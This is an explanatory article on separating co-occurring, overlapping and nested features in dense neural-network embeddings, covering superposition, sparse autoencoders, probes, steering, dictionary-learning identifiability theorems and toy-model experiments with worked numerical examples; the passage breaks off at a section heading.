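# Separating co-occurring and overlapping features in dense embeddings

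## How a dense embedding holds many features at once

Neural networks that process text or images convert each input into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called its embedding. A search engine compares the embeddings of two documents to estimate whether they cover the same subject, and each layer of a language model passes similar vectors to the next. Embeddings are dense, meaning that nearly all of their numbers are nonzero, and usually no single number stands for tennis or the French language. The vector still contains this information, since a simple classifier can often determine from the vector alone whether a text mentions tennis. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in this way.

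Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, try to recover individual features from the vector. They do this to learn what a model represents about an input, or to change one feature without changing the others. Features are hardest to separate when they tend to appear together in the data or when the model stores them along similar directions.

### A sum of directions

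Most work on the problem starts from an additive model. Feature number i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a feature direction wᵢ, a fixed vector that the feature adds to the embedding when it is present. With n features, the embedding h of an input is then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this on a vision model by adding the embedding of a picture of an elephant to that of a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the embedding of a picture showing both. They got the same result with photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. Ten further examples gave statistical support for the effect, which did not appear when they added raw pixels instead of embeddings.

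The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. Its strong form is that networks represent all their features as directions, and its weak form is that they represent some of them this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several exceptions to the strong form. For instance, language models place the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit additions on a spiral. The weak form is so loose that hardly anything could refute it, so Lee and colleagues want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" discs from "yours" with 99% accuracy. *Understanding AI from the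 Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right.

### Why directions overlap

The simplest way to read a feature out of h is to take the dot product of h with the feature's direction. If all directions have length one and are mutually perpendicular, wᵢ · h equals fᵢ exactly and the other features contribute nothing. But an m-dimensional space has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more than m features must let some directions overlap, so that the cosine between them is not zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition.

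Three features in a plane are enough to see what follows. Place their directions 120° apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Every pair has a dot product of −½, so the readout of feature 1 is

w₁ · h = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃

The last two terms are interference, the contribution of other active features to the readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement and adds one step, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

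| Features present, each with value 1 | Embedding h | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference, so the feature is recovered exactly. Two features active together are each recovered at half strength. All three together produce the same embedding as an input with no features, so no readout can distinguish those two inputs.

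No placement of the directions would remove the overlap. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least n(n − m)/m. For three directions in a plane this minimum is 1.5, which is exactly the sum from six overlaps of −½. Overlaps can be smaller in larger spaces, since the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A related bound in Shi and colleagues' survey puts the size of the largest overlap among three directions in a plane at 0.5 or more. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the same formula gives a lower bound of only about 0.03.

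### Why rare features can share a dimension

Most features are rare (few texts mention tennis, and fewer mention cellos), so they can share a dimension with few errors. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with two features in a single dimension, where w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so the embedding is one number, f₁ − f₂. A positive value signals feature 1, a negative value signals feature 2, and the readout fails only when both are present and cancel. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000. A model that reserved the dimension for feature 1 would miss feature 2 on one input in 100.

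The example depends on deciding by sign, which is a nonlinear step. A purely linear readout of the same number explains at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear classifier is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing. Procedures that search for the sparsest combination of directions can recover even more.

The figure of one in 10,000 also assumes that the two features occur independently. If they always occurred together, they would cancel on every input that contained them, or one input in a hundred, and the embedding would keep no trace of either. Networks can adapt to correlation during training. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found arrangements in which "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas" instead of interfering with it.

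### Co-occurrence, overlap and nesting

When people call two features "related", they may mean any of three things.

Two features co-occur when they are present on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. For example, weather reports that mention thunder usually mention rain. Co-occurrence is a property of the data and does not depend on any model.

Directional overlap is a property of a particular model's geometry. Cellos and postcodes may never appear in the same text, but a model with too few dimensions might still give them directions with a cosine of 0.2. Every mention of a postcode then raises the cello readout by 0.2.

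Features are nested when a specific one implies a general one. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a golden retriever, which is a dog, which is an animal. Nesting is a one-sided form of co-occurrence, since every golden retriever is a dog but many dogs are not golden retrievers. Thunder and rain are not nested, because all four combinations of their presence and absence occur, even if one is rare.

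Features can co-occur, or be nested, even when their directions don't overlap. Suppose a model gives thunder and rain perpendicular directions. Anyone who knows the directions can read both features perfectly, but the directions are harder to learn from data, because the two vectors are mostly added together in a sample of weather reports. The likely result is entanglement, in which one learned direction or unit responds to, or changes, more than one feature.

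### Neurons and rotated axes

A neuron here is one coordinate of the embedding. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which can result from a rotation of the feature directions as well as from superposition, a popular explanation. If two features in a two-dimensional embedding have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each neuron then responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so dot products recover both values without interference.

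Elhage and colleagues note that in some representations, including word embeddings, the architecture does not favor the coordinate axes, so there is no reason to expect features to align with them. Shi and colleagues review networks that had ample room for every feature, but where random starting weights still led several features to the same neuron. Barez and colleagues accordingly class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. Whether or not superposition occurs, the features to look for are directions, which examining neurons one at a time will not find.

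### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer that searches for directions without labels. Researchers train it on a large collection of embeddings from the model under study. Its hidden units are called latents, and the number of latents is its width, which is usually several times the dimension of the embedding. The SAE processes an embedding h as follows.

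1. The encoder computes a number for each latent, a = E(h − b) + c. Each row of the matrix E acts as a template for one latent, and b and c are learned offsets.
2. An activation function σ, in the basic version a ReLU, turns a into the latent values z = σ(a). Most of them should be zero; the others are the active latents.
3. The decoder rebuilds the embedding as ĥ = Dz + b. Each column of D is a direction, and the columns together form the dictionary.
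4. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower a loss, which consists of the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² and, in the basic version, a penalty for using many latents.

Apart from the offset b, the decoder's formula is the same as the additive model, with latents in place of features and dictionary columns in place of feature directions. In every experiment with these tools, it is an open question whether the latents and columns correspond to the model's actual features and their directions. The researcher chooses the dictionary's width, so a large dictionary does not by itself show how many features a model has. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were live.

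L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Penalising this count directly doesn't help training, because a slight change to a weight almost always leaves the count unchanged. The older solution is an L1 penalty, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), which falls smoothly as latent values shrink. Designers usually fix the dictionary columns at length one, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the columns.

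The L1 penalty also pushes a latent's activation below the feature's true value. If a latent has exactly the right direction and the true value is 1, the loss at activation z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

TopK avoids this. Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keep the k largest latents on each input, set the rest to zero and train on reconstruction error alone. The researcher then sets L0 directly by choosing k, but a simple input gets as many latents as a complicated one. Bussmann and colleagues, in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), instead keep the largest latents across a whole batch, with an average of k per input. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two inputs, one with encoder outputs 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, the other with 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first input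 and 2 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest numbers overall, which gives the first input three latents and the second only one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

None of these losses measures whether latents match features, so an SAE may merge features that co-occur. Suppose thunder and rain have perpendicular directions and are both present with value 1. An SAE can reconstruct their sum with two latents, for an L1 penalty of 2, or with one latent along the diagonal, for a penalty of √2 (about 1.41). The reconstruction is identical, but the merged latent has lower L1 and L0. Only inputs with thunder alone or rain alone favor separate latents.

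### Probes and steering

A probe is a classifier trained on labelled embeddings to detect one named feature. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe learns a direction v and a threshold, and classifies the feature as present in an embedding h when v · h exceeds the threshold. Someone has to name the feature and label examples first, so probes can't discover features that nobody thought to look for. A successful probe also shows only that the information is available in the embedding. As Lee and colleagues stress, the model may not use it.

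Steering tests whether a model uses a given direction. The researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the embedding partway through the computation and checks whether the model's output changes as expected. If feature directions are perpendicular, moving along one leaves the others unchanged, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that in practice "orthogonality is rarely perfect". In the three-feature plane, for example, adding w₁ lowers the dot products for features 2 and 3 by ½ each.

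Co-occurrence can distort a steering direction even when the feature directions do not overlap. A common method for finding a steering direction subtracts the mean embedding of texts without the feature from the mean embedding of texts with it. Suppose 80% of reports that mention rain also mention thunder, compared with 10% of reports that do not mention rain. If the two groups are otherwise alike and both features take the values 0 and 1, then under the additive model the difference equals the rain direction plus 0.7 times the thunder direction. Collecting more reports with the same co-occurrence rates makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the thunder component.

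### Scoring a recovered dictionary

Where the true features are known, two scores measure how well an SAE has found them.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the dictionary's directions match the feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the absolute cosine between every dictionary column and every feature direction, pair columns with features one to one so that the total is as high as possible, and average over the pairs. Perfect recovery scores 1. If thunder and rain again have perpendicular directions, an SAE might learn one latent along rain and another along the diagonal between the two. The best pairing matches the first latent to rain (cosine 1) and the second to thunder (cosine 0.71), for an MCC of about 0.85. Half the latents in this dictionary are entangled, so an MCC of 0.8 or 0.9 does not by itself show that an SAE has separated the features.

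F1 compares firing. It treats a latent as a detector for one feature and combines precision, the share of its firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature is present on 10 inputs and the latent fires on 8, of which 6 are correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. The score depends on which feature the latent is supposed to detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature with the closest direction, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) matches it to the feature whose presence correlates best with the latent's activity.

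MCC requires the true directions, which in practice limits it to artificial data, while F1 requires only a record of which inputs contain the feature. The two scores can differ sharply. For example, a latent that points exactly along the "dog" direction but activates on only half of the inputs containing dogs contributes the maximum of 1 to the MCC, but its F1 is 0.67 even with no false positives.

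## Two concepts that almost always appear together: what a limited sample can reveal

Suppose every text in a collection that mentions salt also mentions pepper, and just as strongly, so that f₁ = f₂ on every input. Together the two features contribute

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = f₁(w₁ + w₂)

to each embedding, so the data contain only the sum of their directions. Replacing w₁ by w₁ + v and w₂ by w₂ − v, for any vector v at all, would leave every embedding as it was. More texts of the same kind don't help. Labels on these texts don't help either, because the labels for salt and pepper would be identical. In statistical terms the two directions are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine them. Separating them takes either texts that mention one without the other or an assumption from outside the data.

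The situation improves only slightly if both features are always present but their strengths vary separately. The embeddings then spread over a plane containing w₁ and w₂ instead of a line. Sparsity cannot identify these two directions within the plane, because every input uses both. Independent component analysis would identify them by assuming that the strengths are statistically independent, but that assumption is doubtful for concepts this closely tied.

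### Five informative texts in ten thousand

Real concepts rarely co-occur perfectly. In a sample of 10,000 texts, for example, 95 might mention both salt and pepper, 3 only salt, 2 only pepper, and the rest neither. For simplicity, suppose an observer already knows which texts mention which concepts, so only the directions w₁ and w₂ are unknown. Both directions have length one, and each feature has value 1 when present. All other content acts as random noise, independent from text to text, with mean zero and an expected squared length of 1.

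The observer can estimate the directions by least squares, choosing the pair that minimizes the total squared error over all the texts. The accuracy of the result depends on a small matrix of counts. Its diagonal holds the number of texts that mention each concept, and its other two entries hold the number that mention both:

G = [[98, 95], [95, 97]]

G⁻¹ = (1/481) × [[97, −95], [−95, 98]]

Here 481 is 98 × 97 − 95². The expected squared error for salt is the first diagonal entry of the inverse, 97/481 or about 0.20, so the estimate typically misses w₁ by a distance of about 0.45. Pepper's error is almost the same. The negative entries mean that when the salt estimate errs in one direction, the pepper estimate tends to err in the opposite direction. These errors largely cancel in the sum w₁ + w₂, which has an expected squared error of (97 + 98 − 190)/481 and a typical error of about 0.10.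 In the difference w₁ − w₂ they add up, and the typical error is about 0.89.

The same calculation for some other samples shows which texts matter:

| Texts with both / only salt / only pepper | Error in each direction | Error in the sum | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 3 / 2 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 950 / 3 / 2 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| 95 / 50 / 50 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1 / 97 / 96 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

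The bottom row shows what we would expect if the two concepts were independent, since concepts this rare would appear together by chance in about one text. Its squared error for each direction is about a twentieth of the original sample's. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of texts, so a sample with the original proportions would need about 200,000 texts instead of 10,000 to match the bottom row.

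Collecting ten times as many texts that mention both concepts does little except improve the estimate of the sum. Adding 95 texts chosen for mentioning only one concept reduces the error to 0.11. This is because once the sum is well known, a text with only salt gives a direct measurement of w₁, and a text with only pepper gives an indirect one, the sum minus w₂. The original sample therefore contains about five useful measurements of w₁, which give an average error of 1/√5, or 0.45, when the noise has length 1.

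When the two directions overlap, the difference the observer is trying to measure shrinks, while these errors stay the same. If the cosine between the directions is c, their true difference has length √(2 − 2c). This is 1.41 for perpendicular directions but only 0.63 at c = 0.8, which is less than the error of 0.89. Reaching the same relative precision at c = 0.8 takes five times as much data as it does for perpendicular directions.

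The estimate can still be informative when its error is longer than the true difference. If the noise is spread evenly over hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of the error is perpendicular to the true difference. The estimated difference would then have a cosine of about 0.85 with the true one when the two concepts' directions are perpendicular, and about 0.58 when c = 0.8.

### The same sample without labels

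An unsupervised method has to infer which texts mention salt and which mention pepper while it estimates the directions. The five informative texts are unlabeled, and reconstructing them correctly reduces the error very little. If the true directions are perpendicular, a single column along the diagonal, like the merged latent for thunder and rain, fails only on these five texts. It misses half of the squared length of each, for a total error of 2.5, while the remaining content of the collection has a total squared length of about 10,000. At c = 0.8, the merged column misses only 0.1 per text, for a total of 0.5. A sparse autoencoder with one spare latent can very likely reduce its loss more by using that latent for something else.

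### When the data determine the dictionary

Mathematicians have studied the unlabelled problem without noise or limits on computing time, asking whether only one dictionary fits the data. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) considered embeddings that are sums of at most k out of m features. They assumed the spark condition, which requires different combinations of feature values, each with at most k nonzero entries, to give different embeddings. The three directions at 120° in a plane satisfy this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃.

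Under this condition, Hillar and Sommer proved that a sufficiently varied sample has only one k-sparse explanation, apart from the order and scaling of the features. For example, enough texts that mention salt and garlic in varying strengths span the plane containing those two directions. If another dictionary also represents each of these texts with two columns, many of the texts must share the same two columns, so that pair must span the same plane. Texts about salt and lemon determine a different plane in the same way. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for salt. If salt never appeared without pepper, every subspace containing the salt direction would also contain the pepper direction, and intersecting the subspaces could not separate the two.

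These theorems use very large samples. With 100 features, three active at a time, there are 161,700 possible combinations, and the main theorem uses about 78 billion samples. If the feature strengths are random, four samples of each combination are enough, or 646,800 in total. Every combination still has to occur, though, and correlated features in real text would not meet that requirement.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, replaced this condition with a much weaker one, the singleton intersection property. It requires that, for each feature, the combinations containing it have only that feature in common. In the example with 100 features, 100 combinations are now enough, namely every run of three neighbors when the features are arranged in a circle. The theorem also holds under bounded noise, with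 errors in the directions that grow in proportion to the noise. However, its guarantee still requires 323,401 samples of each combination, or about 32 million in total.

Perfect co-occurrence violates the singleton intersection property, because every text that contains salt also contains pepper. The sample of 10,000 texts can satisfy the property because of its five exceptions, but uniqueness in principle doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Five texts are far fewer than the number in the theorem, and the labelled calculation has already shown that an estimate from them would be very imprecise.

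A small minority of diverse examples can be enough. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, studied data in which an adversary chooses which features occur together in most samples, while a small fraction β of the samples contain random combinations. Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees assumed that features occur nearly independently, and correlated samples can dominate the averages they rely on. Their algorithm recovers the dictionary in polynomial time if its columns are nearly perpendicular and the number of active features is at most roughly the square root of the dimension. The accuracy it can reach does not depend on β, but the number of samples it needs grows polynomially with 1/β because the data must include some of the random combinations.

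Another of their theorems applies when every active feature is +1 or −1 at random. A polynomial number of samples is then enough to recover the features if every *triple* of features occurs together in at least a small share of the samples, though the computation may take exponential time. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan constructed a counterexample showing that it is not enough for every pair to occur together. The triple condition allows two features to occur together every time. The random signs still separate them, because the data contain w₁ − w₂ as often as w₁ + w₂. Most sparse autoencoders assume features that are either absent or positive, such as a mention of salt, and these features never produce w₁ − w₂.

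### Recovering the most prevalent features first

Hillar and Sommer assumed that the number of features is known, which it never is for a language model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let the number of features vary. They assumed that every embedding is exactly a sum of at most K of M features with nonnegative values. They also required every weighted sum of up to 2K feature directions to have a minimum length relative to its coefficients, a stronger form of the spark condition. AI produced the final proofs, which the researchers reviewed and verified in the proof checker Lean.

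Their Theorem 1 applies when every set of K features occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary with M columns that reproduces all the embeddings with at most K columns active at a time is then the original with its columns reordered. Every dictionary that reproduces the embeddings needs at least K active columns on some input, and one with fewer than M columns needs at least 2K.

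Peng and colleagues explain why this happens with the example of a person who always sees trees next to sidewalks and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own. They then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk half of the first. Their vocabulary is no smaller than if it contained "tree" and "sidewalk", and they need two words to describe a lone tree instead of one.

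Theorem 2 is closer to what a sparse autoencoder does, because it allows the dictionary to be too small and the reconstruction to be approximate. It limits co-occurrence by requiring that whenever one feature is present, each other feature is absent with probability at least ρ, for some fixed ρ above zero. For simplicity, it assumes that exactly K features are active on each input. Their strengths can be correlated, but every region of possible strengths must have nonzero probability.

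Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most prevalent. A dictionary with m columns and near-optimal loss then recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

for a constant C that does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some column has a cosine close to 1 with the feature direction, and that the corresponding latent has an F1 close to 1. The guarantee therefore covers the most prevalent features first and extends to rarer ones as the dictionary grows.

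For salt and pepper, ρ can be at most 2/97, about 0.02, since only 2 of the 97 texts with pepper lack salt. The constant C in the proof is larger than a multiple of 1/ρ, so closely tied features may need a much higher prevalence, or a much wider dictionary, before the theorem applies to them. The theorem does not apply at all when ρ = 0. The proof uses the same idea of intersecting subspaces and, for each other feature, requires inputs that contain feature i but not that other feature.

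This result concerns the full distribution of inputs, so it doesn't give the number of texts needed. It also assumes that training reaches a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. Even then, if the prevalence of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be covered grows only as the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width doubles it. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features in simulations and also tested the theory's predictions on two text-embedding models.

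### Nested features leave one direction open

Nesting violates the condition in Theorem 2, because a text about golden retrievers always has the feature "dog". It also violates the singleton intersection property for "golden retriever", because every combination that contains "golden retriever" also contains "dog". The property can still hold for "dog", since the combinations that contain it may have no other feature in common.

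The consequence is a precise ambiguity. Write f₁ and w₁ for the general feature, or parent, and f₂ and w₂ for the specific one, or child. For any number λ,

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = (f₁ + λf₂)w₁ + f₂(w₂ − λw₁)

The right-hand side describes the same embedding with a different child direction and a stronger parent. For λ ≥ 0 it is equally sparse, because the parent is already present whenever the child is. With parent direction w₁ = (1, 0), child direction w₂ = (0, 1) and both features at 1, the embedding is (1, 1). At λ = 1 the formula gives 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 1), which is also (1, 1), but the altered child direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true one. The two versions can't be told apart using nested data alone, however much there is, although a penalty on the latents' values might favor one. Peng and colleagues rule out negative values of λ by allowing a child to be stronger than its parent,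 since a negative λ would then sometimes make the parent's value negative.

The two features are still active on the same inputs, so the ambiguity does not affect F1. Theorem 3 therefore guarantees recovery of activations but not of directions. It applies to families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. Each child must have at least some fixed probability of being the one present, and families must sometimes occur without one another. If a family is prevalent enough, a near-optimal dictionary has separate latents that detect the parent and each child. The prevalence threshold has the same form as before, except that the dictionary needs room for three columns per family. An SAE that satisfied this theorem could score nearly perfectly on F1 and poorly on MCC.

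### Agreement between training runs

Nobody can compare an SAE with the true features of a real model, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) aims for consistency between training runs instead. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent runs, each with unlimited data, produce approximately the same dictionary and latent values, apart from order and sign.

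The main theorem guarantees this when both runs reconstruct nearly every input accurately and two further conditions hold. First, the dictionary columns active on any two inputs, taken together, must be close to perpendicular to one another. Second, for every latent, there must be pairs of inputs that share that latent and no other. The second condition rules out two latents that are always active together. It also rules out nested latents, because two inputs that share the child always share the parent.

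All these conditions concern the *learned* latents. If salt and pepper always co-occur and both runs merge them into one latent, the runs agree perfectly and the theorem can still hold. Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the true features, as Nelson and colleagues argue, but it does not show that a pair has been separated.

Even near-identifiability is hard to achieve. In artificial data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, the dictionaries from different runs of a standard TopK SAE had an average cosine of only 0.61 after matching. Nelson and colleagues allowed negative latent values, added a penalty for overlap among columns likely to be active together, and gave the encoder several steps instead of one. These changes raised the average to 0.999, or to 0.93 when the true directions were drawn in clusters so that some overlapped strongly. On activations from Pythia-160M,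 a small language model, the SAE with all the changes reached 0.80, slightly below the standard SAE's 0.81. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization problems are responsible, since the modified SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of those they tried.

### How many samples the theory asks for

A method cannot learn a direction that never appears in its data. If each of p features is present with probability θ, seeing all of them at least once requires on the order of (1/θ) log p samples. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, cite this as the only earlier lower bound they knew of that holds for every method. For features that co-occur, the relevant probability is the chance that one appears *without* the other. If two texts in 10,000 mention only pepper, a collection needs about 15,000 texts for a 95% chance of containing at least one such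 text.

Jung and colleagues derived a stronger bound that takes noise into account. For a dictionary whose columns overlap little, the squared error summed over all p columns is, in the worst case, at least

constant × p² / (SNR × N)

where N is the number of samples and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the number of features thus quadruples the samples needed to keep the summed error fixed, or doubles them if only the average error per column has to stay fixed. No algorithm can do better, however much computing time it has.

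The most general version of the bound requires only that the feature values have a finite covariance matrix, so the features need not be independent. But Jung and colleagues in effect define the signal by the largest eigenvalue of that matrix, which grows when features become correlated. Correlation therefore lowers the bound, even though it makes the features' directions harder to tell apart. The bound is still a valid minimum, but it is a poor guide to how much difficulty co-occurrence adds.

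Results showing that a given sample size is sufficient rely on stronger assumptions. Jung and colleagues report a clustering method that needs on the order of p² log p samples, for dictionaries with little overlap and a vanishing share of active features. *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (2013) found that a number of samples proportional to the size of the problem can be enough for an optimal learner that is given the probability model behind the data. *Sparse and spurious* (2014) drops the usual assumption that the nonzero feature values are independent. This relaxes the assumptions about how strong the present features are, not about which features are present together.

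Features need not be independent if the aim is only to reconstruct embeddings. In *On the Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Seibert, Kleinsteuber and colleagues (2014) proved a bound that holds for any distribution of vectors with length at most one, however correlated the features. With high probability, the average loss on n samples differs from the loss on the whole distribution by at most an amount proportional to √(log n / n). The bound holds whether the dictionary has separate columns for salt and pepper or has merged them.

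## What small trained networks do with correlated features

The salt and pepper calculations started with two given feature directions. In a real model, training sets the directions, and those of co-occurring features may not be perpendicular. Researchers can study where training puts them by using small networks that compress known features, because they can then tell which feature each learned direction represents.

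### Pairs of features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to pass n feature values through an embedding with fewer dimensions, m, and then recover them. Such a network builds the embedding h by the additive model and estimates each feature as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where bᵢ is a learned offset. Training adjusts the directions and offsets to reduce the squared error of the estimates. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. In a correlated pair, both features were present or both were absent, but their values were independent. In an anti-correlated pair, at most one feature was present at a time.

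With m = 2, training on two correlated pairs of features made the directions within each pair perpendicular, so only features from different pairs overlapped. Training on two anti-correlated pairs made the directions within each pair opposite. With three correlated pairs, the six directions formed a hexagon in which the members of each pair were adjacent.

The readouts explain much of what these networks do. If the directions of a pair have length one and cosine c, the readout of the first feature is f₁ + cf₂ before the offset and the ReLU. Opposite directions (c = −1) therefore suit an anti-correlated pair, whose features never appear together, but not a correlated one. A positive c makes both readouts of a correlated pair too large, but it can't make either feature read as present when it is absent, because neither ever appears without the other.

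In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular to one another. The overlap was again between directions from different sets. If real networks did the same, features that appear in the same texts would hardly interfere with one another.

### When a pair collapses

If a network has room for only one direction for each pair of correlated features, it stores (a + b)/√2, where a and b are the features' values, and drops the difference (a − b)/√2. The sum is the pair's first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions in order of decreasing variance.

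The network keeps the sum because it varies more than the difference. If p is the share of inputs on which the pair is present, the variance of (a + b)/√2 is 7p/12 − p²/2, and that of (a − b)/√2 is p/12. At p = 0.1, the sum's variance is 6.4 times the difference's, so keeping the sum loses far less than keeping the difference. When only the sum is kept, an input with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 has the same embedding as one with a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, and a linear readout returns 0.6 for both features on either input. The embedding no longer contains the difference, so no probe or sparse autoencoder could recover it, however many examples it had.

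Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, varying the probability p that features were active. Up to about p = 0.05, all six features kept their own directions. One pair collapsed into a single direction between roughly 0.05 and 0.15, two pairs between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25 and 0.5. Above that, the solution was equivalent to PCA. The features in a pair therefore stayed separate when they were rare, which is also when an observer has the fewest examples of them.

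### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Pairs that always co-occur model language only crudely. Prieto and colleagues instead took their correlations from real text, in a setting they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept its 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words. Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones marking which words appear in a block of 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs). They trained on about 1.6 million blocks and validated on 180,000.

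The network has the same form as the one in the 2022 experiments. Every word is a feature, so the true features are known, while the pattern of co-occurrence is that of Wikipedia. Writing out the dot product splits each reconstruction into two parts:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is the interference.

To see when interference helps, remove the ReLU and measure every feature relative to its mean, which makes the offsets unnecessary. The best linear network then projects the list of feature values onto its top m principal components. Suppose the data vary along no more than m directions, or in other words that their covariance matrix has rank at most m. The projection then changes nothing, and f̂ᵢ = fᵢ. Subtracting the signal leaves

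interference = fᵢ − ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

The interference is proportional to the signal and supplies exactly the part that the signal lacks. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

The smallest example has a one-dimensional embedding and two features, with f₁ = f₂ on every input. The best network sets w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, so the readout of feature 1 is ½f₁ + ½f₂ = f₁, which is half signal and half interference. A collapsed pair has the same arrangement. The collapse destroyed information in the 2022 experiments because a and b had independent values, but no information is lost here because the two features are always equal.

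The covariance of real text has only approximately low rank, so some variation falls outside the top m components. This variation can make a word's readout positive in blocks that don't contain the word. The ReLU and a negative offset remove many of these false positives, so the same network can use both constructive interference and filtering.

### Why weight decay favors overlap

Weight decay, which developers commonly use when training language models, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. A network that relies on the ReLU to filter out interference needs directions of length about one, because the signal is ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ. Its squared weights therefore add up to about n, the number of features it represents. The projection's squared weights add up to only m, the number of dimensions.

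In the example with two identical features, the squared lengths add up to 2 for perpendicular directions of length one, but only ½ + ½ = 1 for the overlapping directions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total would be about 10,000 for directions of length one and about 200 for overlapping directions. Weight decay and a narrow embedding therefore both push training toward overlapping directions for words that co-occur, provided that the shared components reconstruct the data well enough.

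### Twelve artificial months

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on twelve artificial features, one for each month, arranged in a circle. For each sample, they picked a point in the year, added a little noise, and made months closer to that point more likely to appear. With their default settings and without the noise, the chosen month appears 95% of the time, a month two places away 62%, a month three places away 12%, and the opposite month less than 0.1%.

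The arrangement of the months changed with the number of dimensions. Below six, the network with a ReLU arranged them in the circular pattern of the top principal components, just as a purely linear network did. From six to ten dimensions, it placed anti-correlated months in opposite directions and used the ReLU to remove the negative readouts. Six dimensions are enough for this because each can hold one pair of months. At twelve dimensions, every month had its own perpendicular direction. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, so they do not determine the geometry on their own.

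### Clusters and the circle of months

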